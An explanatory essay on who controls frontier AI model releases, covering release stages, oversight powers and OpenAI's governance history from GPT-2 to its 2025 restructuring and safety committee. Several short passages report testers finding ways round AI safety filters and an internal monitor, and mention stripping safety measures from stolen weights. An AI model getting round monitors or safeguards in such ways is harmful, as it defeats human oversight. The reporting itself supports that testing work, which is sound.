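# Who decides when a breakthrough AI system is released

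## How a release decision is made and who can take part in it

A developer releases an AI model when it lets people outside the company use it. In the United States, that decision belongs to the developer by default, because Congress has passed no law requiring companies to ask permission first. Other parties can still influence it. Directors can overrule a chief executive, investors can attach conditions to their money, and government testers can examine a model before the public sees it. In June 2026, the US government got Anthropic, one of the leading developers, to take down models it had already released. How much these parties can do depends on what they know and how early they learn it.

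The models in dispute are frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability yet reached. The group changes every few months. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, listed seven in May 2026, one from each of seven developers. All seven were available to the public, but they were not the most capable models in existence. Sexton added that Anthropic and OpenAI had newer ones that only selected organisations could use, because they were so strong at attacking and defending computer systems. Statutes use something easier to measure than capability, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The threshold is 10^25 in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in the California and New York laws.

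Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Most leading US developers therefore keep the weights on machines they control and let customers send requests over the internet, which is known as hosted access. The company can log those requests, refuse some of them, or cut a customer off. It loses these controls over anyone who steals the weights. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a thief could also retrain the model to remove its safety measures. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A government order to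 withdraw a hosted model can work, but no order can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

### From training to general release

While a model is in training, hardly anyone outside the company knows it exists. The chief executive can start, delay or abandon the work, and the board can overrule the chief executive. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, objected that developers build in secret and announce only on release, which exposes the public to risks it doesn't know about. Even a voluntary announcement is hard to check. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had put off the early training of its next model from November to January, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. A critical blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*,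 replied that outsiders had not seen the original date and would not see the new one. That seems right, although, as the post notes, Anthropic's stock-market prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Testing overlaps with training and continues after it. Staff measure what the model can do and compare the results with the company's safety framework, its written rules for assessing a model's dangers and deciding what safeguards it needs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Elements they share include thresholds of dangerous capability, security for the model's weights, measures against misuse, and conditions under which the company would halt its deployment plans.

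On paper, a framework can stop a release, but the company writes it, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can revise the text. In its answer to a survey in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), for example, OpenAI wrote that models with "Critical" capability would need extra safeguards even during development, but that it had no such models yet and expected to update the framework before it reached that level. California's law (and New York's, from January 2027) requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, but Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for the contents.

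Outside testers join at this stage if the company invites them. METR had three weeks of access to OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers unreleased versions of the filters that screen a model's use. The testers found several ways round the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them. Invited testers learn about the system and can put their findings to the company, but they have no authority to make it delay a release.

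Internal use is a company's own use of a model before, or without, any release to outsiders. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it, and the company then declined to put it on general release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that employees may use versions that comply with any request, and that a company may let the model change experimental code or launch training runs, which it would never allow a customer's copy to do. A model in internal use can therefore help build its successor before any outsider has tried it.

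Internal use produces none of the signals that outsiders rely on to scrutinize a system, such as user reports, press coverage and rivals' analysis. Regulators cannot find out on their own which internal systems exist. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries come without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism for independent verification. In nuclear regulation, by contrast, government inspectors work inside the plant and see monitoring data as it comes in.

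The next step is often a limited release, in which the developer gives access to outside organisations it has chosen, called trusted partners, on terms it sets. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026), a Georgetown University research centre's notice of a TIME article, described leading companies increasingly restricting their most capable models in this way and raised the question of who should govern access. Partners learn a good deal about the model but may hesitate to publish unflattering findings for fear of losing access. To address this, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" that would choose the early users instead of the company.

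General release makes the model available to any customer or member of the public. Its existence is then public, and many people test it, deliberately or not. The company can still withdraw a hosted model. Some models never reach general release, and others go straight to it from internal use without a limited release.

### Being informed, advising, attaching conditions, stopping

People use "review" and "oversight" for several different powers. A party may be told about a release, advise on it, attach conditions to something the company wants, or be able to stop the release, and only the last of these powers is binding.

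Information is the least of the four, but the others are of little use without it. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would let regulators demand a developer's code, data and weights, but Kwon and Casper point out that regulators would first have to know which company to ask. Boards can also lack information. In September 2026, six technology executives signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, the agreement asks each company to have an independent committee of directors oversee its safety controls and receive reports from internal and external reviewers.

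The project team advises on the release. It includes the engineers and safety staff who built and tested the model, and they usually know the most about it. Government reviewers also advise, chiefly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models and works with developers on a voluntary basis. Commissions, which are groups of experts or officials that a government appoints to consider a question, often only advise, though a law can give them more power. President Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. He did not say how it would operate, so it is unclear which of the four powers it would have.

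Investors attach conditions to funding, and government departments attach them to contracts. In principle the company can refuse the terms and give up the money or the contract, but it may not be able to afford to. If a developer depends on a single backer, that backer's conditions may work much like a veto.

Inside the company, the chief executive has the day-to-day power to stop a release. The board can also stop one, because directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. At some developers, a trust or a non-profit foundation chooses directors. Outside the company, an agency can issue a binding order only where it has legal authority, for example under export controls, which require a government licence before technology goes to a foreign country or person. Legislatures can create any of the four powers, but slowly. In Congress, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress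 saves us from AI disaster*, a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and overriding a president's veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House of Representatives. The states have moved sooner, with duties that mostly produce information. California's law took effect in January 2026, and Tam, in *United States*, lists New York's for January 2027 and yearly independent audits in Illinois from 2028.

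A government can have more power over a release than its formal role suggests. In June 2026, OpenAI said it would comply with a voluntary executive order and let the government examine its models before release (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). Formally, this lets the government get information and give advice. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) was describing the arrangement as licensing in practice, which means the government can stop a release. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company that expects an order if it ignores a request has good reason to treat the request as an order.

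### Why neither side is easy to trust

A company that decides alone may release a model too early. It earns little from the model until customers can use it, and delay gives rivals time to catch up. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

The company may also keep a powerful system to itself. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to grow reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because a release would help their competitors. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap between internal and public models lets the technology advance faster than society can understand it and respond. The most extreme worry is that a small group could use such a system to seize power. Holding a model back for safety also widens the gap, though disclosing information about the model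 without releasing it might ease this trade-off. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish outlines of what their internal models do and roughly how many employees have access, and give regulators the sensitive details. The public would then know more about these models but have no more access to their capabilities.

Officials with a veto over releases could use it to favour a friendly company, punish a critical one, or demand changes unrelated to safety. After the administration's interventions with Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, the blog post *Are frontier models really too dangerous?* warned that an increasingly authoritarian government would be tempted to shape how models describe the world. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the government should be able to block a model after testing by a qualified third party, but only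 over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that would accelerate the other three. He also asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", and writes that too much state power is "the road to tyranny". Limits like these help only if outsiders can check that officials keep to them. In October 2026 the framework for the federal review was still unpublished, and Conner listed which models it covers as an open question.

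### GPT-2 and the four questions

To see who held power over a particular release, one can ask who made the decision, what information they relied on, who could have stopped the release, and what happened. The 2019 dispute over GPT-2 is a simple case to try these questions on. It was an early public dispute over a company, OpenAI, withholding a model on its own judgment.

OpenAI alone decided how to release GPT-2, a text-generating model with 1.5 billion weights. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described the model that February. Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its seven authors. The company published a much smaller version and kept back the full model, the training data and the training code. The authors had seen fluent samples, but they based the decision mostly on a forecast that people could use such a model for misleading news, impersonation and spam. They called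 the decision an experiment and wrote that they were "not sure that it is the right decision today". The decision annoyed many researchers, who could not reproduce the results without the code and the details of training.

Nobody outside OpenAI had formal power to stop or force the release of GPT-2, but outsiders could build the model themselves. By August, two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling had replicated it, and *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI knew of five groups that had done so.

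OpenAI meanwhile moved to a staged release of GPT-2, publishing larger versions one at a time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the release, explains that the intervals left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. In May, OpenAI published a version with 345 million weights and shared the two largest versions with partners in AI and security research, an arrangement that would now count as a limited release. It published the full model nine months after the first announcement. By then, Cornell University researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of the full model's text. It scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the last increase in size seemed to add little. Other researchers had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence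 of misuse so far".

That finding does not show whether the caution was worthwhile. The model may have been fairly harmless, or the delay may have helped, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. OpenAI's reasoning in May is more useful for later cases. It published the 345-million-parameter version partly because many others could already train a similar model, so withholding it would have achieved little. A developer far ahead of its rivals cannot make that argument, and if it withholds a model, outsiders have to wait much longer for a substitute.

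## OpenAI's investors and the conditions on their money, 2019 to 2026

OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shareholders when it withheld GPT-2 in February 2019. The next month it announced a company that could take investors' money. Those investors would want the company to sell products, but OpenAI had said publicly that it might one day refuse to sell its most powerful system.

OpenAI's founders, who included Sam Altman and Elon Musk, set it up in 2015 because they did not want a profit-seeking corporation to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They also worried that one person might control such a system. But donations could not pay for the computers OpenAI needed. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a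 letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, GPT-3 took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier.

In 2019, OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board kept control. Investors and employees could earn profits up to a cap, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI warned investors that its duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that it might never make one. It also reserved the governance of AGI for the nonprofit. The board could therefore refuse to release a dangerous model without breaking any promise to investors.

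Reporting quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026) describes one director, Holden Karnofsky, objecting that the arrangement undervalued the nonprofit. It cites notes from the time that record him voting against it, but the minutes record an abstention, and OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining.

Microsoft's first investment, $1 billion in 2019, also weakened a commitment in OpenAI's charter. The charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. As the deal was closing, Dario Amodei, then head of OpenAI's safety team, found that its terms let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. Amodei says Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman does not remember this. The provision gave Microsoft a say in whether OpenAI could hand its work to someone else,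 but not a veto over releases.

By 2023 Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. Fortune (2023), which had seen documents on the deal, wrote that OpenAI would effectively hand over control to Microsoft until it had repaid the money and more. OpenAI's lawyers reject that description, pointing out that Microsoft never had a seat on the nonprofit's board, only a non-voting observer role that it gave up in July 2024 after less than a year.

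### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's six-member board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting or warning investors. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had sent three other directors about seventy pages of messages and personnel documents. In accompanying notes, he alleged that Altman had misled executives and the board, including about safety procedures. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had supplied some of the material. She later testified that Altman had told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, as Futurism's *Under Oath* reports.

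On Thursday 16 November the directors voted to dismiss Altman, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. On Friday Sutskever invited him to a video call and read out a statement dismissing him. The board told the public only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications", and on legal advice it gave no examples. It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as a director, and made Murati interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the dismissal moments before the public announcement.

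Within hours, the venture-capital firm Thrive Capital suspended a large investment it had been about to complete. The deal valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let many employees sell shares, some for millions of dollars. Thrive suggested it would go ahead only if Altman came back.

Over the weekend Altman gathered advisers and lawyers at his home in San Francisco and kept in close touch with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would set up a new AI group for Altman and anyone who left OpenAI to join it. On Monday, staff circulated a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back. More than 750 people, almost the whole company, eventually signed it, including Murati.

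The board gave in late on Tuesday 21 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, the AI-policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley lost their board seats. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Altman had suggested all three in a text to Nadella. The departing directors had demanded an outside inquiry into Altman's conduct. It ended in March 2024 with Altman and Brockman still in charge, and OpenAI never published a written report.

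Investors had leverage over the board without overruling its legal power, because Thrive could withhold money it had not yet paid and Microsoft could hire the staff. Microsoft's offer was believable because it already supplied the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models and held a licence to the technology. The directors could have kept the company's name and charter but lost nearly everyone who knew how to build a model. Sutskever later testified that he believed OpenAI "would be destroyed" if Altman did not return. He also called the dismissal rushed and blamed the board's inexperience, so a better-prepared board might have held out longer.

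The pressures strengthened one another, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The share sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back, and Microsoft gave them somewhere else to work. OpenAI's lawyers say there is "zero support" for the claim that the staff acted for money. One former employee who signed the employees' letter has called the lawyers' statement a lie, saying that people had millions of dollars at stake and that many signers did not trust Altman but thought the company would not survive otherwise.

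Much of the sworn evidence about those days comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk lost in May 2026 because he had filed too late. The verdict therefore did not settle whose account of the dismissal was right.

### The AGI clause

In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, but Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI itself. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* places that decision with OpenAI's board. Declaring AGI would have stopped Microsoft from selling the system, but left OpenAI's nonprofit free to release it or keep it off the market.

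The charter's definition of AGI was too loose for a contract worth billions. Willison (2026) traces the wording through successive agreements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under an unpublished 2023 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would reportedly reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This is a strange test if the aim is to keep a dangerous system out of commercial hands, because a model could be dangerous well before it could generate that much profit, and Microsoft would keep its rights until it could.

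*OpenAI has an AGI problem* explains that OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and regain control of its technology, while Microsoft had a reason to delay any declaration. In October 2025, the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The announcement by OpenAI (2025) did not name the panel's members or give any criteria.

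The same agreement made a declaration of AGI much less important. Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and that licence now covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement did not specify the guardrails or who would judge them. Once a declaration took effect, Microsoft would still lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with it. Microsoft would also lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods at that point, or in 2030 if that came sooner.

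Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's plans, called the end of the nonprofit's right to govern AGI "a poignant loss" in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI could no longer use the clause to keep AGI from being commercialised. The coalition's objection seems right about the licence. If OpenAI decided in 2028 that a model was too dangerous to sell, Microsoft might still have a contractual claim to it, and the outcome could depend on those undefined guardrails.

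In February 2026 the two companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for establishing it were unchanged, but in April they rewrote the contract, so the panel had little time to matter. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI's payments continue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, both took that phrase to mean the AGI clause was dead. The announcement did not mention the research methods, so the panel may formally have one job left, concerning those.

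OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, though neither company has confirmed the figure. According to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), Microsoft took in $10 billion from its dealings with OpenAI in the three months to September 2026, almost 11% of its sales. Its stake in OpenAI had fallen to 24%, from about 27% after the October 2025 restructuring. Microsoft now has more income at risk if OpenAI sells less. OpenAI has become less dependent on Microsoft, since it can sell through any cloud provider and Amazon has said it plans to invest $50 billion.

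### Money in exchange for a new structure

Altman's dismissal alarmed investors. Fortune (2025) reported that they told him they did not want the nonprofit's board to be able to endanger their money again. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profit. The new company would control its own operations, and the nonprofit would focus on charitable work in fields such as health care and education.

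In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, committed $30 billion to OpenAI but could withdraw up to $10 billion of that if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring by the end of the year. Microsoft also had to agree to the restructuring, so SoftBank's deadline probably gave Microsoft more leverage in the talks over the AGI clause.

After objections from former employees, charities and others, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all. SoftBank's finance chief said that from its point of view "nothing has really changed". Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI's lawyers sent a letter to California's attorney general, who could still block the restructuring plan.

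In the letter, the lawyers argued that OpenAI could not pursue its mission without conventional investment terms. Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI that year, and Google had committed $75 billion. OpenAI was competing with them for researchers and computers while offering investors and employees an unfamiliar kind of stake with capped returns. The lawyers wrote that many potential investors had turned down recent funding rounds for that reason, and that the money OpenAI did raise was "conditioned on near-term structure changes". They warned that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable purpose might develop AGI first. Under the proposed structure, they wrote, the nonprofit would appoint the new company's directors and could remove them at any time.

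The lawyers were asking a regulator for approval, so they had good reason to stress how badly OpenAI needed the change. Press reports had described its October 2024 funding round as oversubscribed, meaning that investors offered more than OpenAI wanted. Both accounts could be true if some investors stayed away while others were eager to invest. The SoftBank terms, at least, show that the condition was real. But the letter does not establish that giving investors ordinary shares required removing the profit cap or ending the mission's priority over profit, which the old company's rules had guaranteed. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance mission and profit, and legal scholars have found no case in which a Delaware court held such a company liable for neglecting its public purpose.

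OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained conditions that put the mission first in safety decisions. The nonprofit received 26% of the shares and lost its claim on profits above the cap. It also received a right to more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this gives the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer speed, even when it is judging whether a model is safe to release.

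Shareholders gained a way to act against directors. The nonprofit alone appoints them, but a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove them, with a limit of one-third of the board in any twelve months. If votes follow shareholdings, the other owners have enough to do this without the nonprofit. The power is too slow to settle a dispute over next week's release, though directors who know about it may think twice before they delay a profitable model for long. (Anthropic's shareholders have an override too, over the trust that helps choose its board.)

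### Investors and particular releases

Investors have so far helped reverse the choice of a chief executive and made OpenAI change its legal form, but there is much less evidence that they have decided when it releases a model.

Some of Microsoft's contract terms affect where and in what form OpenAI releases a model, but they do not let Microsoft order the release of a model that OpenAI wants to hold back. The April 2026 agreement requires OpenAI's products to appear first on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. The October 2025 agreement allows OpenAI to publish a model's weights if the model meets undisclosed capability criteria. This implies that the contract had previously restricted such releases, although OpenAI had published the weights of two models that August.

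Microsoft's staff also took part in safety reviews of OpenAI's models and helped judge whether they were ready. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to examine models above agreed levels of capability, both before their first release and before either company put them into a product. Microsoft has said the board reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4.

In late 2022, however, Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India before the board had evaluated the model. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, described the episode at the Musk trial, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think the model itself was very risky but worried about the precedent, because people had to be able to rely on the reviews, which would matter more as models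 became more powerful.

Altman briefed the board for hours in December 2022 without mentioning the test. Directors learned of it by accident, when an employee took McCauley aside afterwards and asked whether she had heard about the breach. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test but also that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leaders about it at the time. Both claims can be true only if the advice came from staff below those leaders, or if Microsoft heard the objection and ran the test without telling them.

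Users in India had used the chatbot months before its strange conversations made headlines in February 2023 (Fortune, 2023). That year, Microsoft told Semafor only about tests in India "based on earlier models", which had begun in late 2020. Microsoft first denied that the Indian test had used GPT-4 and later confirmed that it had. Microsoft therefore did not feel bound by the board, and outsiders could not tell that anyone had skipped a review.

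Microsoft then launched GPT-4 in Bing in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released the model itself. OpenAI had warned Microsoft that it might take time to reduce the chatbot's inaccurate and strange answers, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. This is the clearest case of an investor deciding a release, but Microsoft was releasing its own product. It could do so because it had a licence to the technology and a copy of it, neither of which came from its shareholding.

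The same reporting contains evidence that Microsoft did not control OpenAI's timetable. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft employees worried that it would draw attention away from the new Bing. If Microsoft had controlled the date, it could have delayed the launch.

Commercial pressure can also influence a company without anyone giving an order. After GPT-4's release, Jan Leike, who would soon co-lead a new safety team at OpenAI, wrote to the directors that the company was putting "the product and revenue above all else". His complaint is good evidence of OpenAI's priorities, but it doesn't show much about who set them, because revenue matters to investors but a company with no outside shareholders would need it too.

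OpenAI's own managers were the people known to have dealt with the timing of GPT-4o's launch in spring 2024. In an account carried by the Sun Journal, an OpenAI representative told reporters that the team testing for dangerous abilities knew it would have little time before the launch date. In April, Murati and other leaders agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of the model that the team had already checked.

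## OpenAI's safety committee and the attorneys general's conditions

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI's managers decided how to handle GPT-4o's launch. That September, the nonprofit's board gave its Safety and Security Committee, made up of some of the board's directors, authority to oversee how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can stop a release that management wants. In October 2025, OpenAI promised two state attorneys general that the committee would keep this power.

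### Why two states had a say

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, neither of whom regulates AI, could intervene because OpenAI was a charity that wanted to reorganise a very valuable business, and state law makes them responsible for protecting charities' assets. In California this duty extends to charities from other states if they hold assets or do business there. In Delaware, where OpenAI's founders incorporated it, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

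Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert to a for-profit company. Her office hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to study the deal. Jennings's spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*) that the state does not often intervene in a corporation's charter, and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was running a separate investigation.

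Jennings and Bonta pressed OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in control, then spent months negotiating the terms of the new plan. They had leverage because an objection could have delayed the deal past SoftBank's deadline at the end of 2025. On 28 October both announced that they would not object.

### What OpenAI promised

California's terms are in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). Delaware obtained nearly identical terms in its Statement of No Objection.

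The coalition Not For Private Gain (2026) considers the most important promise to be that OpenAI's directors will consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, when they decide questions of safety or security. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". If a three-month delay would cost OpenAI $1 billion in sales, directors could weigh that loss against the mission on an ordinary business question, but on a safety question they would have to ignore its effect on shareholders.

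This rule is less strict than it sounds, because a director can treat money as a means to the mission. A director who, like OpenAI's lawyers, fears rivals that have no charitable purpose could vote for an early release on mission grounds alone.

OpenAI has also caused concern by dropping the word "safely" from the mission statement in its latest tax filing, after including it in every earlier one (Fortune, 2026). This probably doesn't change what directors must do, because the memorandum ties their duty to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not to the tax form.

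The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair cannot be a director of the company. The chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter may attend all the company's board meetings and receives all the information its directors receive. The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.

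The memorandum describes the committee's power in two ways that could work quite differently. One clause lets the committee halt a release, so a release goes ahead unless the committee acts. Another requires a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If that means every release needs the committee's consent, a release would have to wait for members who were busy or undecided. OpenAI has not published the contract, so it is unclear whether each release needs consent.

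The nonprofit also appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or to create new shares that carry a vote on directors.

The attorneys general mostly obtained access to information for themselves. Senior executives must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office every quarter, and directors from the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company, a change to the mission, a weakening of its own right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California. It must also give advance notice of any important change to the safety committee's authority.

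None of these clauses requires OpenAI to tell the attorneys general about a coming release or lets them stop one. The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its promises or the nonprofit's directors neglect their duties. Not For Private Gain argues that they could therefore act if the safety committee let a dangerous release through for commercial reasons. That reading is plausible, but they might learn of such a failure only after the model was in use.

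### From test results to a release

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets out how a model gets to the committee. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities in three fields: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI research. They rate a model High if it could make an existing route to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before release. They rate it Critical if it could open up a new route, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too.

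The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI staff. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation that management can accept or reject. The safety committee can then ask for more information and overrule management.

The advisory group can't stop a release, but it strongly influences what the committee knows, because the directors do not run tests themselves. If the group underestimates a model, the directors may see no reason to step in, although the memorandum allows them to hold back a model that has passed every test.

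In August 2026, OpenAI said that a model called Astra might have Critical ability in cyberattacks. The framework still lacked the update OpenAI had planned for Critical models. OpenAI promised to update the framework and paused many of Astra's training and testing jobs until they met stricter security rules. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. It said that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra that week, according to a TechCrunch report carried by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026).

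Not For Private Gain credited OpenAI for the pause but objected that the company was improvising safeguards that the framework should have specified in advance. These included isolated test environments, stronger encryption of the weights and extra monitoring. The safeguards may have been good, but the committee had no written standard for deciding whether they were enough, and it would have had to judge them while the company was preparing to launch.

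The framework was out of date in other ways. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year but had last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring. It therefore did not mention that OpenAI now consisted of a nonprofit and a separate company, or that the committee could halt a release even if the model was below the risk thresholds.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier models, and with the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The coalition Not For Private Gain compared the two documents and called the new one "watered-down". In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, to work with outsiders to test models and safeguards, and to have the Safety Advisory Group decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The coalition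 found none of these commitments in the newer document, which says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. The Preparedness Framework also covers models in internal use, while the newer document deals mostly with models OpenAI has released.

The difference matters because California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation if it fails to follow the framework it publishes under SB 53, and the framework OpenAI published under that law contains its weaker set of promises. A company has an obvious reason to promise less where a broken promise can bring a fine. OpenAI has kept its stricter Preparedness Framework in effect, but it could probably loosen those rules without breaking SB 53.

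Watchdogs have already accused OpenAI of breaking that law. The Midas Project said in September that OpenAI had released Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In February, OpenAI had disputed a similar accusation about an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

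### Evidence that the committee uses its power

The best evidence comes from the trial in Musk v. Altman. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that many other times it had asked for information or more data before its final review, which delayed the model. He also said OpenAI had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

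This sworn testimony, from the person best placed to know, suggests that the committee does more than approve what management sends it. The committee may affect releases more by asking questions than by formally objecting, since waiting for an answer delays a release even if nobody has objected. The mention of a final review also suggests that the committee normally reviews models before release, though it is unclear whether they need its approval.

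The testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why. It also omits dates, so one or both formal requests might have come before the October 2025 agreements. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has only asked for delays that did the company little harm. A week's wait for more test data would be weaker evidence of the committee's power than a refusal to release a finished product while a rival was launching one.

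### Part-time directors and overlapping boards

In September 2026 the coalition Not For Private Gain argued that the committee might not be able to do its job. All the committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million to $3.3 million after OpenAI set up its for-profit business in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026), and the nonprofit made its first full-time hires only in March 2026.

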